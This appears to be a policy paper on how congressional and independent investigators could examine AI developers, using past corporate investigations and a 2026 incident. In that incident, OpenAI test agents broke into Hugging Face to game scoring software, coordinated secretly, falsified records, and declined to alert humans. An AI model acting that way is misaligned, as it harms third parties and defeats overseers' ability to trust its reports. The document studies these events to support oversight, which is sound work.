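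The timing also added to suspicions of a political motive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had told investors its views on AI safety could bring it "disproportionate regulatory action". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which had publicly rebuked Anthropic earlier that month. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic would find it harder to show retaliation, since its models had broken into other organisations' systems and OpenAI had received a demand too.

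The FTC also intends to demand records from outside organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, the evaluator that helped investigate OpenAI's break-in. The agency could check the developers' answers against outside records, and Irregular, which ran several of the tests, would be an even better source. But METR gets its access by agreement, and developers may show an evaluator less if they come to expect that a prosecutor will get whatever they show.

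As of early December, the FTC did not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement, and it had published none of the companies' documents. It was also not publicly clear whether any executive had testified. The agency must keep such documents confidential in most circumstances, but the law does not let it withhold them from Congress. A committee that wants OpenAI's messages from 27 June may therefore find it easier to ask the FTC than to fight OpenAI for them.

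### The chair chooses the subject

In 2019, a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee investigated the technology companies' market power. In February 2025, the committee's Republican chair, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. He believed that governments had pressed technology companies to censor Americans.

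Jordan turned to AI in March, writing to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Musk's xAI. The letters were not subpoenas, although the companies could see what had happened to the first group. Jordan wanted records of any attempt by the Biden administration to influence their models' training data, algorithms or outputs.

A developer could have complied in full without producing any documents about a model that deceived its testers or escaped its restrictions. Jordan's wider inquiry did obtain a significant admission on the subject he had chosen. In September 2025, Alphabet told the committee that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos about COVID-19 that did not break its rules.

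Many other inquiries follow the same pattern. MoFo's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's survey of April to June 2026, lists Democrats asking grocery chains about AI pricing and asking investors and technology companies about data centres. Republican chairs were asking companies about their use of Chinese models. OpenAI's team noticed agents reaching the internet in May, but nothing in the survey suggests that any committee was asking for records of such activity at the time.

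### When the documents are missing or false

A demand for documents can obtain only those that the company wrote, kept and admits to having. For years, for example, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. A 2020 lawsuit by Epic Games obliged Google to preserve relevant evidence, but the company left each employee to decide which chats to save. In one chat, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked for the chat history to be turned off and then tried to delete the request.

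Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps, and in 2023 it stopped automatic deletion for employees who had a duty to preserve records. Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve records and had intended to keep evidence from the other side. He told the jury that it could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. Two other federal judges later criticised the same practice in government cases but did not punish the company. Officials who send an early preservation demand should ask which messaging systems delete messages automatically and get written confirmation that the deletion is off.

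Research that never happened leaves almost no trace, whereas deleted messages leave a gap that someone may notice. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research into children's safety in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said managers ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager said that strangers had propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

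The next month, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, DC gave some support to part of this account in a lawsuit over teenagers' mental health. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold those exchanges, because there was sufficient reason to think it had sought the advice to further a fraud. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that it had not deleted any findings. The ruling concerned access to documents and did not decide the lawsuit. It suggests that an inquiry into AI safety could usefully ask a company for every proposed test that it cancelled, narrowed or postponed, with the name of whoever made the decision, since proposals usually leave a record even when the research does not.

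A company may also keep good records and give false answers about them. In 2016 the FTC was investigating an old data breach at Uber, and the company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified about its security on 4 November. Ten days later, hackers told him about a new breach, in which they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

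Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC about the second breach, so they unknowingly kept misleading the agency. The FTC agreed to a settlement in 2017 without knowing about the breach. Uber's new chief executive disclosed it that November and fired Sullivan. The company later admitted that its staff had concealed the breach, and avoided prosecution. At his trial, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the payment was a legitimate reward for finding a security flaw and that others at Uber, including a lawyer, had known. Prosecutors had records and testimony from his own team. One member recalled being told that outsiders should hear "this investigation does not exist". The jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

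OpenAI's August reply to Casar left out the Medicare break-in, perhaps because the people who wrote it had not heard about it. Officials can make such omissions less likely by requiring the heads of security and testing to sign the answers, and requiring the company to correct an answer within days if it learns something new.

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. When police and later the victims' lawyers looked for that data, Tesla did not produce it, and for years the company said it did not have it.

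The lawyers obtained the car's Autopilot computer and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly to examine it. He recovered traces proving that the upload had reached Tesla, and the company then found the data on its servers. Tesla's lawyer conceded that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that anyone had hidden the data on purpose. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, and said it would appeal. The verdict did not settle why the data had gone missing.

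The victims could disprove Tesla's answer because they had a piece of its hardware and someone who could read it. Most of the equivalent evidence about a frontier model is on servers the developer controls.

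## Investigations run by professional staff

Professional investigators routinely check a company's answers against other evidence, as the victims' lawyers did in the Tesla case. They go back and forth between the records and the people who wrote them until they can explain what happened. This takes much longer than a hearing or a letter, sometimes years longer.

### How an investigation works

Carl Levin led many investigations as a US senator, and Elise Bean was his staff director. Their paper *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness* (2018) explains that congressional staff usually begin by reading what government auditors and researchers have already written. They then talk to experts, victims and the company, and ask for documents. Formal interviews and public hearings come later, if the case needs them.

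This approach would suit an inquiry into the decision on 27 June 2026 to let OpenAI's ExploitGym test continue. Investigators could use the messages from that day, the on-call roster and any written rules about when to stop a test to decide whom to interview and what to ask.

The staff would then build a timeline of when each event happened, when someone recorded it, and who knew about it at the time. OpenAI's timeline would show at least eight days when responders knew about the agents' message board but the heads of incident response did not. A timeline also exposes gaps in the record. If the responders exchanged forty messages before noon and none afterwards, they may have deleted some, moved to a phone call or taken a break, and an investigator can ask them what happened.

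Interviews should start with junior staff, who saw the events themselves and can explain the jargon. An investigator who has spoken to the on-call engineers will notice if an executive describes a decision differently. Company lawyers often sit in on these interviews and can warn later witnesses about the questions, so it helps to hold related interviews close together and to let employees bring their own lawyers.

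Investigators interview senior witnesses last, and should usually ask for their account before showing them the documents. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this technique in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees. Each trainee questioned a student who had either stolen a wallet or had an innocent reason to be near it. Trainees who had learned to ask about their evidence before revealing it correctly judged whether the student was lying in 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the others. Lies are harder to detect in executives than in students, since the executives' company supplied the documents and their lawyers know what to expect. An honest executive may also have forgotten an old email, so investigators should show the document and listen to the explanation before drawing any conclusion.

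Next, the investigators try to prove their draft wrong. Someone who did not write it checks every factual sentence against its source, and the people it criticises see the relevant passages and reply. UK public inquiries must warn people before making significant criticisms of them. This catches mistakes but also gives lawyers a chance to cause delay. Finally, the investigators publish their report with the interview transcripts and documents behind it, leaving out only what would help attackers or expose private individuals.

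Comparing sources works because they have different weaknesses. The person who wrote a message can explain that it was a joke, and the message's date can show that the writer has misremembered when they learned something. A supplier or a victim has less reason to protect the company. The Senate's study of CIA interrogations lacked this check because its staff had records but did not interview the officers involved.

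### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened an investigation within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. The committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says the investigation took 18 months. Staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, and conducted two dozen official interviews. The committee also held five hearings. Employees could contact the committee through a whistleblower link, and it released interview transcripts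 with its 238-page report, according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

Committee staff had done most of their work before they interviewed the two people who had run the 737 MAX programme. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) had already counted 20 official interviews in its preliminary findings of March 2020. Staff interviewed Michael Teal, the former chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, the former general manager, that May. They did not always interview junior people first, since they had interviewed the FAA's head of aviation safety in December 2019.

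The most important discovery concerned a simulator test that Boeing ran in November 2012 to see how quickly pilots would react if MCAS switched on when it should not. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds, the time assumed in federal guidance. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in aviation normally means the loss of the plane. An engineer then emailed colleagues to ask whether they should assume that some pilots would not react in time.

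Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about it. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said it had no record of sharing the documents, and the rules did not require it to share them. The finding became public at a committee hearing in October 2019.

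The interviews revealed gaps in what the people in charge knew about MCAS. An investigator with only the documents might well have assumed that these people had read them. Teal had approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He confirmed to staff that he had not known at the time that it relied on a single sensor, that it could switch on repeatedly, or that Boeing had the ten-second result. He learned about that result only while preparing for the interview. Leverkuhn had not known about it either.

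Teal also said that no engineers reported directly to him, adding that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". If he was telling the truth, Boeing had a worse problem than one dishonest manager, because crucial information could circulate among engineers for years without reaching the person who approved the design. A public hearing limited to whether Teal had known of any danger would not have uncovered this problem.

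The committee's records also contradicted or filled out several other accounts.

| Subject | What Boeing or the FAA had said | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| A cockpit warning about faulty sensors that did not work on more than 80% of the planes | Boeing blamed its software supplier | Boeing had tested and approved the software in 2015. It noticed the fault in 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash |
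| The status of MCAS | Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system | Notes from a 2013 meeting warned that calling it new might bring more certification work and training |
| Simulator training | Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need it | Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required it |
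| Contact between Boeing and the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, between the crashes | Bahrami could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing | In emails from January 2019, Bahrami and a Boeing vice president arranged to speak about the first crash |

The supplier's evidence about the broken warning was especially useful. A supplier has reasons to shift blame, but Boeing's test records supported this account. One of the supplier's employees also told staff that the supplier had wrongly believed Boeing was keeping airlines informed.

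Some findings are stronger than others. Committee staff wrote that Bahrami's recollection was "not accurate", but conceded that they did not know whether the call had taken place. An email arranging a call does not prove that anyone made it, and a critical reader of the draft should have caught this. The staff were more careful about Boeing's request that the FAA remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing made the request within hours of approving the more powerful version, which looked suspicious, but the staff said it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the two.

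The Southwest contract shows that Boeing had a motive to avoid simulator training, but not that its managers thought the training was necessary. One slow reaction in a simulator is also not enough to estimate how many pilots would be that slow. But other investigators reached compatible conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that Boeing had not tested how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

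Boeing appears to have been more forthcoming than the government. The committee asked the FAA for records in April 2019, and 17 months later it still could not tell how much was missing. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, suggested narrowing the request. Committee staff supplied 13 searches to run on the files of 27 officials, but the department never told them which searches it had run. It also refused to hand over a draft FAA review of MCAS because it was unfinished, though it let staff read the draft remotely.

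### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office case shows what can happen when legislators ask the right question without professional staff to investigate. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu that often showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many local branches, cover these shortfalls, and by 2015 it had prosecuted more than 700 people using Horizon data. Their guilt often depended on whether the accounts were reliable and whether anyone else could alter them remotely.

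On 3 February 2015, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, told the House of Commons business committee that the organisation had found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. Ian Henderson, a professional investigator whose firm, Second Sight, had been examining sub-postmasters' complaints since 2012, told the same hearing that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files he needed. But the Post Office was paying Second Sight, and it ended the firm's contract the following month.

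By then, the Post Office had strong evidence against its own position, but the MPs had none of the following documents. In July 2013, one of the Post Office's external lawyers warned that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had helped convict sub-postmasters, had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. In 2014, the accounting firm Deloitte reported that some Fujitsu staff had enough access to change branch data. Four days before the hearing, Vennells emailed colleagues to ask whether remote access was possible. She wrote, "I need to say no it is not possible", and asked them to explain why.

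Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and about 550 others took the Post Office to court. Their lawyers sought Fujitsu's records of individual incidents and its Known Error Log, a catalogue of faults in the Horizon software. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. After the main trial on the software finished in 2019, it handed over thousands of earlier versions of log entries that it had said no longer existed.

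Bates's side also had a junior witness, Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s. Roll said that he and his colleagues could change branch data remotely, and sometimes did so without the sub-postmaster knowing. A Fujitsu manager disputed this in a witness statement and later had to correct himself. An IT expert on each side studied the fault records. Roll's memory might not have been enough alone after 15 years, and few people could have understood the fault records without help, but his testimony and the records together were very persuasive.

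| Date | Where the answer came from | Were the accounts reliable, and could anyone alter them remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Vennells, at the select committee | The Post Office had found no evidence of miscarriages of justice |
| August 2015 | A Post Office statement, after Roll spoke to the BBC | Nobody could edit the transactions that branches had recorded |
| July 2016 | The Post Office's lawyers, replying to the sub-postmasters' claim | A few Fujitsu specialists could, in theory, change or delete transactions |
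| December 2019 | The High Court's judgment | The early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and Fujitsu could change data without a sub-postmaster's knowledge |
| July 2025 | The first volume of the public inquiry's report | Some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that early Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate |

The judge, Peter Fraser, had largely settled the technical question by December 2019, almost five years after the hearing. But the court did not have the lawyer's 2013 warning, which came out only in November 2020, when sub-postmasters were appealing against their convictions.

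A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, examined who had known what. It began in 2020 without legal powers and gained them in June 2021. Even then the Post Office was slow to produce documents, and in July 2023 Williams had to postpone the Fujitsu engineer's testimony because thousands of them had arrived late. The inquiry had heard nearly 300 witnesses by the end of 2024. Vennells testified under oath in May 2024 and was shown her 2015 email. She said she had trusted colleagues too much and did not believe there had been a conspiracy. The email looks bad, but someone who expected the reassuring answer to be true could have written it.

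MPs in 2015 could have asked the Post Office whether Fujitsu kept a list of Horizon's faults, and demanded to see it. A small team with one software expert might have thought to do this within a few weeks. The team would still have needed legal powers to get the list, because the Post Office later resisted disclosing it in court.

### Measuring the quality of investigations

Levin and Bean propose judging an investigation by its quality, bipartisanship, credibility with others and effect on policy. For each, they list questions an outsider could answer, such as whether investigators contacted the main subjects and whether the evidence supported the findings. Their approach is much better than counting hearings, which they think could encourage committees to run many shallow inquiries.

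The Boeing investigation gathered good evidence but had little bipartisan support. Democratic committee staff wrote the report, and the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, dismissed it as partisan. The report probably had some effect on policy, because in December 2020 Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS. But several other bodies had also recommended changes, so we cannot tell how much the report contributed.

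Agreement between the parties is useful but can mislead. Legislators who distrust each other but accept the same facts have probably checked them, but they may also agree because nobody has looked closely. In early 2015, most people with power over the Post Office wrongly accepted that Horizon worked. A credible and influential report can also be wrong. Levin and Bean's suggested questions do not include whether the findings held up when better evidence appeared years later, which would be the most direct test of accuracy. They acknowledge that their questions may not be objective enough to identify effective investigations reliably.

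Selin and Moore, in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), measured how often investigations happen by collecting 744 fact-finding reports that the main House and Senate oversight committees, or their members, produced between 1999 and 2021. Only about 42% of the reports were connected to a hearing, so studying hearings alone misses much of what committees do. About 39% were joint work by both parties, which is surprisingly high for committees with a reputation for partisan conflict.

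These figures count reports and don't measure accuracy. The shortest report, a single page about a plan to buy $13,000 treadmills for couriers of nuclear materials, counts as much as the longest, which runs to 3,592 pages. The study is also mainly about oversight of the federal government, and Selin and Moore call it exploratory. But it does show that Republicans and Democrats investigate together often enough to make a joint inquiry into AI companies a realistic aim.

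Findings differ on how much investigations depend on which party is in charge. In *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, Reynolds and Maehr (2023) compared the House in 2019–20, when Democrats ran it under a Republican president, with the House in 2021–22, when Democrats held both the House and the presidency. Hearings that scrutinised the executive branch fell from 405 to 323, and letters fell to about a third of their earlier number. The pandemic had inflated the number of letters in 2020, so the political effect was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Selin and Moore found little link between divided government and the number of hearings or reports, but they studied only two committees, over a much longer period.

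Staffing may explain part of the difference. Reynolds and Maehr cite research which found that the House and Senate usually hold more oversight hearings when the president belongs to the other party, but that this effect disappears in committees with few staff. A committee can want to investigate but lack the people to do it. These studies again count hearings and letters, and Reynolds and Maehr left out inquiries into private companies. A shortage of staff would probably also make investigations less accurate, because there would be fewer people to read the documents, but none of this research tests that.

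### Delay, expertise and politics

Legislators could learn far more about OpenAI from an investigation like the one into Boeing than they did from letters in 2026. But it would be slow. A committee that started on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and took 18 months would report in January 2028. Any House subpoenas would lapse a year earlier, and a new chair might not renew them.

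Technical staff are also scarce. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientific experts. A frontier developer can pay an engineer several times what a committee can. Committees can borrow people from the Government Accountability Office, but Levin and Bean note that its investigations may take a year or more. Two or three people who can read an agent's logs, and who don't hope to work for the company next year, would make a big difference, so a team would not need dozens of AI researchers. The Boeing inquiry drew on outside engineers and whistleblowers, and each side in the Horizon trial relied heavily on one IT expert.

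An investigation also depends on the majority party, which controls the subpoenas. Some legislators have investigated using public information instead. Levin and Bean cite Senator Tom Coburn, who had no power to compel evidence but published regular reports on wasteful federal spending from 2008 to 2014. He could draw on extensive public records of government spending, but most of the records that matter in an AI incident are private.

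The record of past investigations probably makes the method look better than it is, and nobody can calculate a success rate because most of the failures are missing. People remember the Boeing and Horizon inquiries because they uncovered something. An investigation that runs out of time or cannot get through a million documents may end with a short statement, or with nothing at all. Selin and Moore found no formal rules for archiving committees' investigative records, and committees sometimes withdraw documents from public view for political reasons. Levin and Bean add that some necessary investigations never start.

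The famous cases also had unusual advantages. Regulators had grounded every 737 MAX, so Boeing had strong reasons to cooperate. The sub-postmasters' lawsuit had hundreds of claimants and a commercial funder, but legal and funding costs still took most of the £57.75 million settlement. An AI incident that injures nobody is unlikely to create the same pressure.

### Could investigators keep pace with AI?

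Developers now replace models faster than a traditional investigation can report on them. Anthropic briefed a House committee on Mythos in May 2026, and by late July the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A report published in 2028 on how any of these models behaves would be mostly of historical interest.

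But much of what investigators look for changes more slowly than the models do. The Boeing inquiry's most useful findings were about the organisation, such as that Teal did not know the test result and that Boeing decided to keep quiet about a broken warning. The equivalent questions for OpenAI are who can stop a dangerous test, how an alert reaches that person, and whether anyone gets in trouble for raising one. Releasing a new model does not necessarily change the answers. AI companies reorganise quickly, so these findings would also go out of date, but probably over years rather than months.

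Investigators can also publish in stages. Air accident investigators normally issue a preliminary report about 30 days after a crash. Indonesia's investigators did so after the first 737 MAX crash and included data from the plane's flight recorder. Their final report took almost a year. The House committee published its preliminary findings a year after it began investigating.

A first report on an AI incident could list the confirmed events, the records investigators have secured and the open questions. It should avoid explaining why the model acted as it did, since even Anthropic at first got that wrong about its own models.

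A permanent team would be faster than one that a committee assembles after each scandal, because it would already know how developers store their logs, which teams handle alerts and which outside firms run the tests. The Senate could house such a team in its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can investigate corporate misconduct and has run complex inquiries since the 1950s. However, the subcommittee's leadership changes with the Senate majority. A body like the National Transportation Safety Board, with its own budget and investigators, would be better protected from politics, but creating it would require a new law.

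Such a team would need to secure the model as well as the messages. Investigators could still examine Boeing's planes and simulators years later, but a developer can retire a model within months, so the first preservation demand should cover the model's weights, scaffolding and logs. Investigators would then need permission to use them, as the outside researchers OpenAI brought in that summer found.

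## Access to a developer's logs, models and researchers

OpenAI kept a copy of the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but the outside researchers it invited in could not run it. By the time they arrived on 29 July 2026, OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model, and it told them that its own researchers no longer had access either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, describe what they could learn without the model.

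Their investigation was private and depended on OpenAI's invitation, so it was not an official inquiry. But it produced an unusually detailed public record of what outsiders found, which helps predict what officials would learn if a developer gave them similar access.

### Why documents and interviews may not be enough

A committee with a subpoena could obtain OpenAI's messages from 27 June and question the staff who wrote them. This evidence would probably explain why the ExploitGym test continued, but much less about why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, because no employee was watching the agents.

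The agents' reasoning is in their transcripts, and the researchers eventually received about 1,300 of these. Many were several million tokens long, and a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, reading them all at a normal speed would take one person about a century of full-time work.

Interviewing staff does not solve this problem, because they have not read the transcripts either. OpenAI was still investigating when the outsiders arrived, and its staff kept changing their minds about what had happened. Investigators may have to work with the company to find out why a model did something.

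On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what an independent root-cause investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Retraining a model without some of its data could also show which data had caused the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

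### Six days at OpenAI

| What METR's proposal asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the internal model that ran the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
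| Searches of training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour.

All seven questions are about the agents and the test, not OpenAI's staff. The researchers had not agreed to examine the 27 June decision, although it fell within the dates OpenAI had set for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the full extent of the security damage, or the quality of its own investigation. They did not look at whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents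 would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, which probably explains why Senator Blumenthal referred to a single week of data and Representative Casar to 18 days. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and their takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could always describe the general terms of the arrangement, and could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe it.

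### What changed with each visit

OpenAI originally planned for two days. It invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data.

| Visit | New evidence | What the researchers could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, and the full message board late on the last day | They could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | More time with the same data, and answers about how OpenAI had selected it | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but most of the activity was missing |
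| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | They could trace nearly every message to its author, and found that agents had altered some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a sensible way to start a security investigation but a poor way to find out what the agents were doing overall. On the second visit, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find who had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and put the figure at about 30%.

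For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find every agent that had used the main board. The researchers ran their check again and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and a likely author for all but one of the rest. They concluded that agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly overconfident, since one unexplained message in a sample of 100 is consistent with about 5% coming from agents missing from their data. Even so, 95% coverage is a much better basis for a report than 30%.

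The extra data also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The researchers had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it meant a stage of some project. They learned from the fuller transcripts that it was a name, usually for an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

On 3 August, the researchers had asked for data that would let them check whether anything was missing. They offered to carry on without it if they could say so in the report. OpenAI accepted, saying that the data would take substantial extra time to collect. Twelve days later, it provided most of what they had asked for. When a developer says a request would take too long, officials should ask how long it would take and whether they can ask for the data later.

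### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's technical report and the independent one both came out on 26 August. OpenAI's covers a longer period and gives much more detail about which systems the agents entered. The independent report better explains why the agents entered them.

According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The agents believed the software would check how they had got each answer. They broke into Hugging Face partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had not included in the software.

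The evidence for this motive is good but not entirely clear-cut. The researchers had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of the attack. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring software, but also labelled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully. The distinction still matters for prevention, because a developer that thought its agents only wanted the answers might move the answers somewhere safer and leave the main cause in place.

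The researchers also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Interviews with OpenAI's staff could not have established this.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The independent report summarises the instructions but does not reproduce them either.

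The independent report also does not confirm OpenAI's. Although OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's dates for what its staff knew in May and June therefore still rest on the company's word.

### Altered records and unreliable readers

Records made while an AI agent was working are weaker evidence if the agent can change them. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified.

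The known cases were small and obvious, and most were experiments to see whether falsification would work. The agents that explained themselves said they wanted to fool the scoring software and did not mention human investigators. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes, but they thought it unlikely because they would have expected to find some moderately sophisticated cases too, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the researchers having searched well.

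The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Investigators can partly make up for this by comparing the developer's logs with records that the agents could not reach. For example, Hugging Face kept its own log of the attack, though that log would not show what the agents were thinking.

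The researchers also relied on AI to read most of the evidence. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, label behaviour and write summaries, then checked selected passages by hand. The summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to send Hugging Face a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

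GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using a participant to summarise the evidence would be unacceptable in most investigations, but the alternative here was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. The researchers thought a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

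Future investigators could reduce the problem by having models from different developers read the same transcripts, and by testing the models on cases where the investigators already know the answer. For example, if a model finds 40 of 50 planted transcripts with known falsified entries, it probably misses about a fifth of such cases. If it also finds 96 falsified transcripts that weren't planted, the true number of those is likely to be around 120. This only works if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The OpenAI researchers knew their search had missed some falsified records and expected the true share to be somewhat above 7%.

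### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics objected to calling it independent. OpenAI chose the dates and could refuse questions, delete text and decline to invite the same people next time. The critics thought three researchers and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and compared the arrangement unfavourably with an air accident investigation, in which the airline does not decide what the investigators may examine.

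Defenders replied that the realistic alternative was to have only OpenAI's own report. The company let the researchers return, gave them unredacted transcripts, and let them publish findings that reflected badly on it. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

They also wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, when their private version had more than a hundred, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. By their account, it removed nothing else important without letting them say so.

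The critics are right about OpenAI's control, but its power to set the questions seems to have done more harm than its power to edit the report. The redactions removed some detail, while the scope excluded the questions of why staff let the test continue, what had gone wrong in training, and whether the fixes would work.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much more time to study a different kind of question, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models rapidly improve their successors may have less time to notice dangers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

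| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' behaviour in one incident | The speed of AI development |
| Time | Six days | About eleven weeks |
| Staff | Three people | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About fifteen |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models |
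| Effect of redaction | Little important evidence removed, according to the researchers | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

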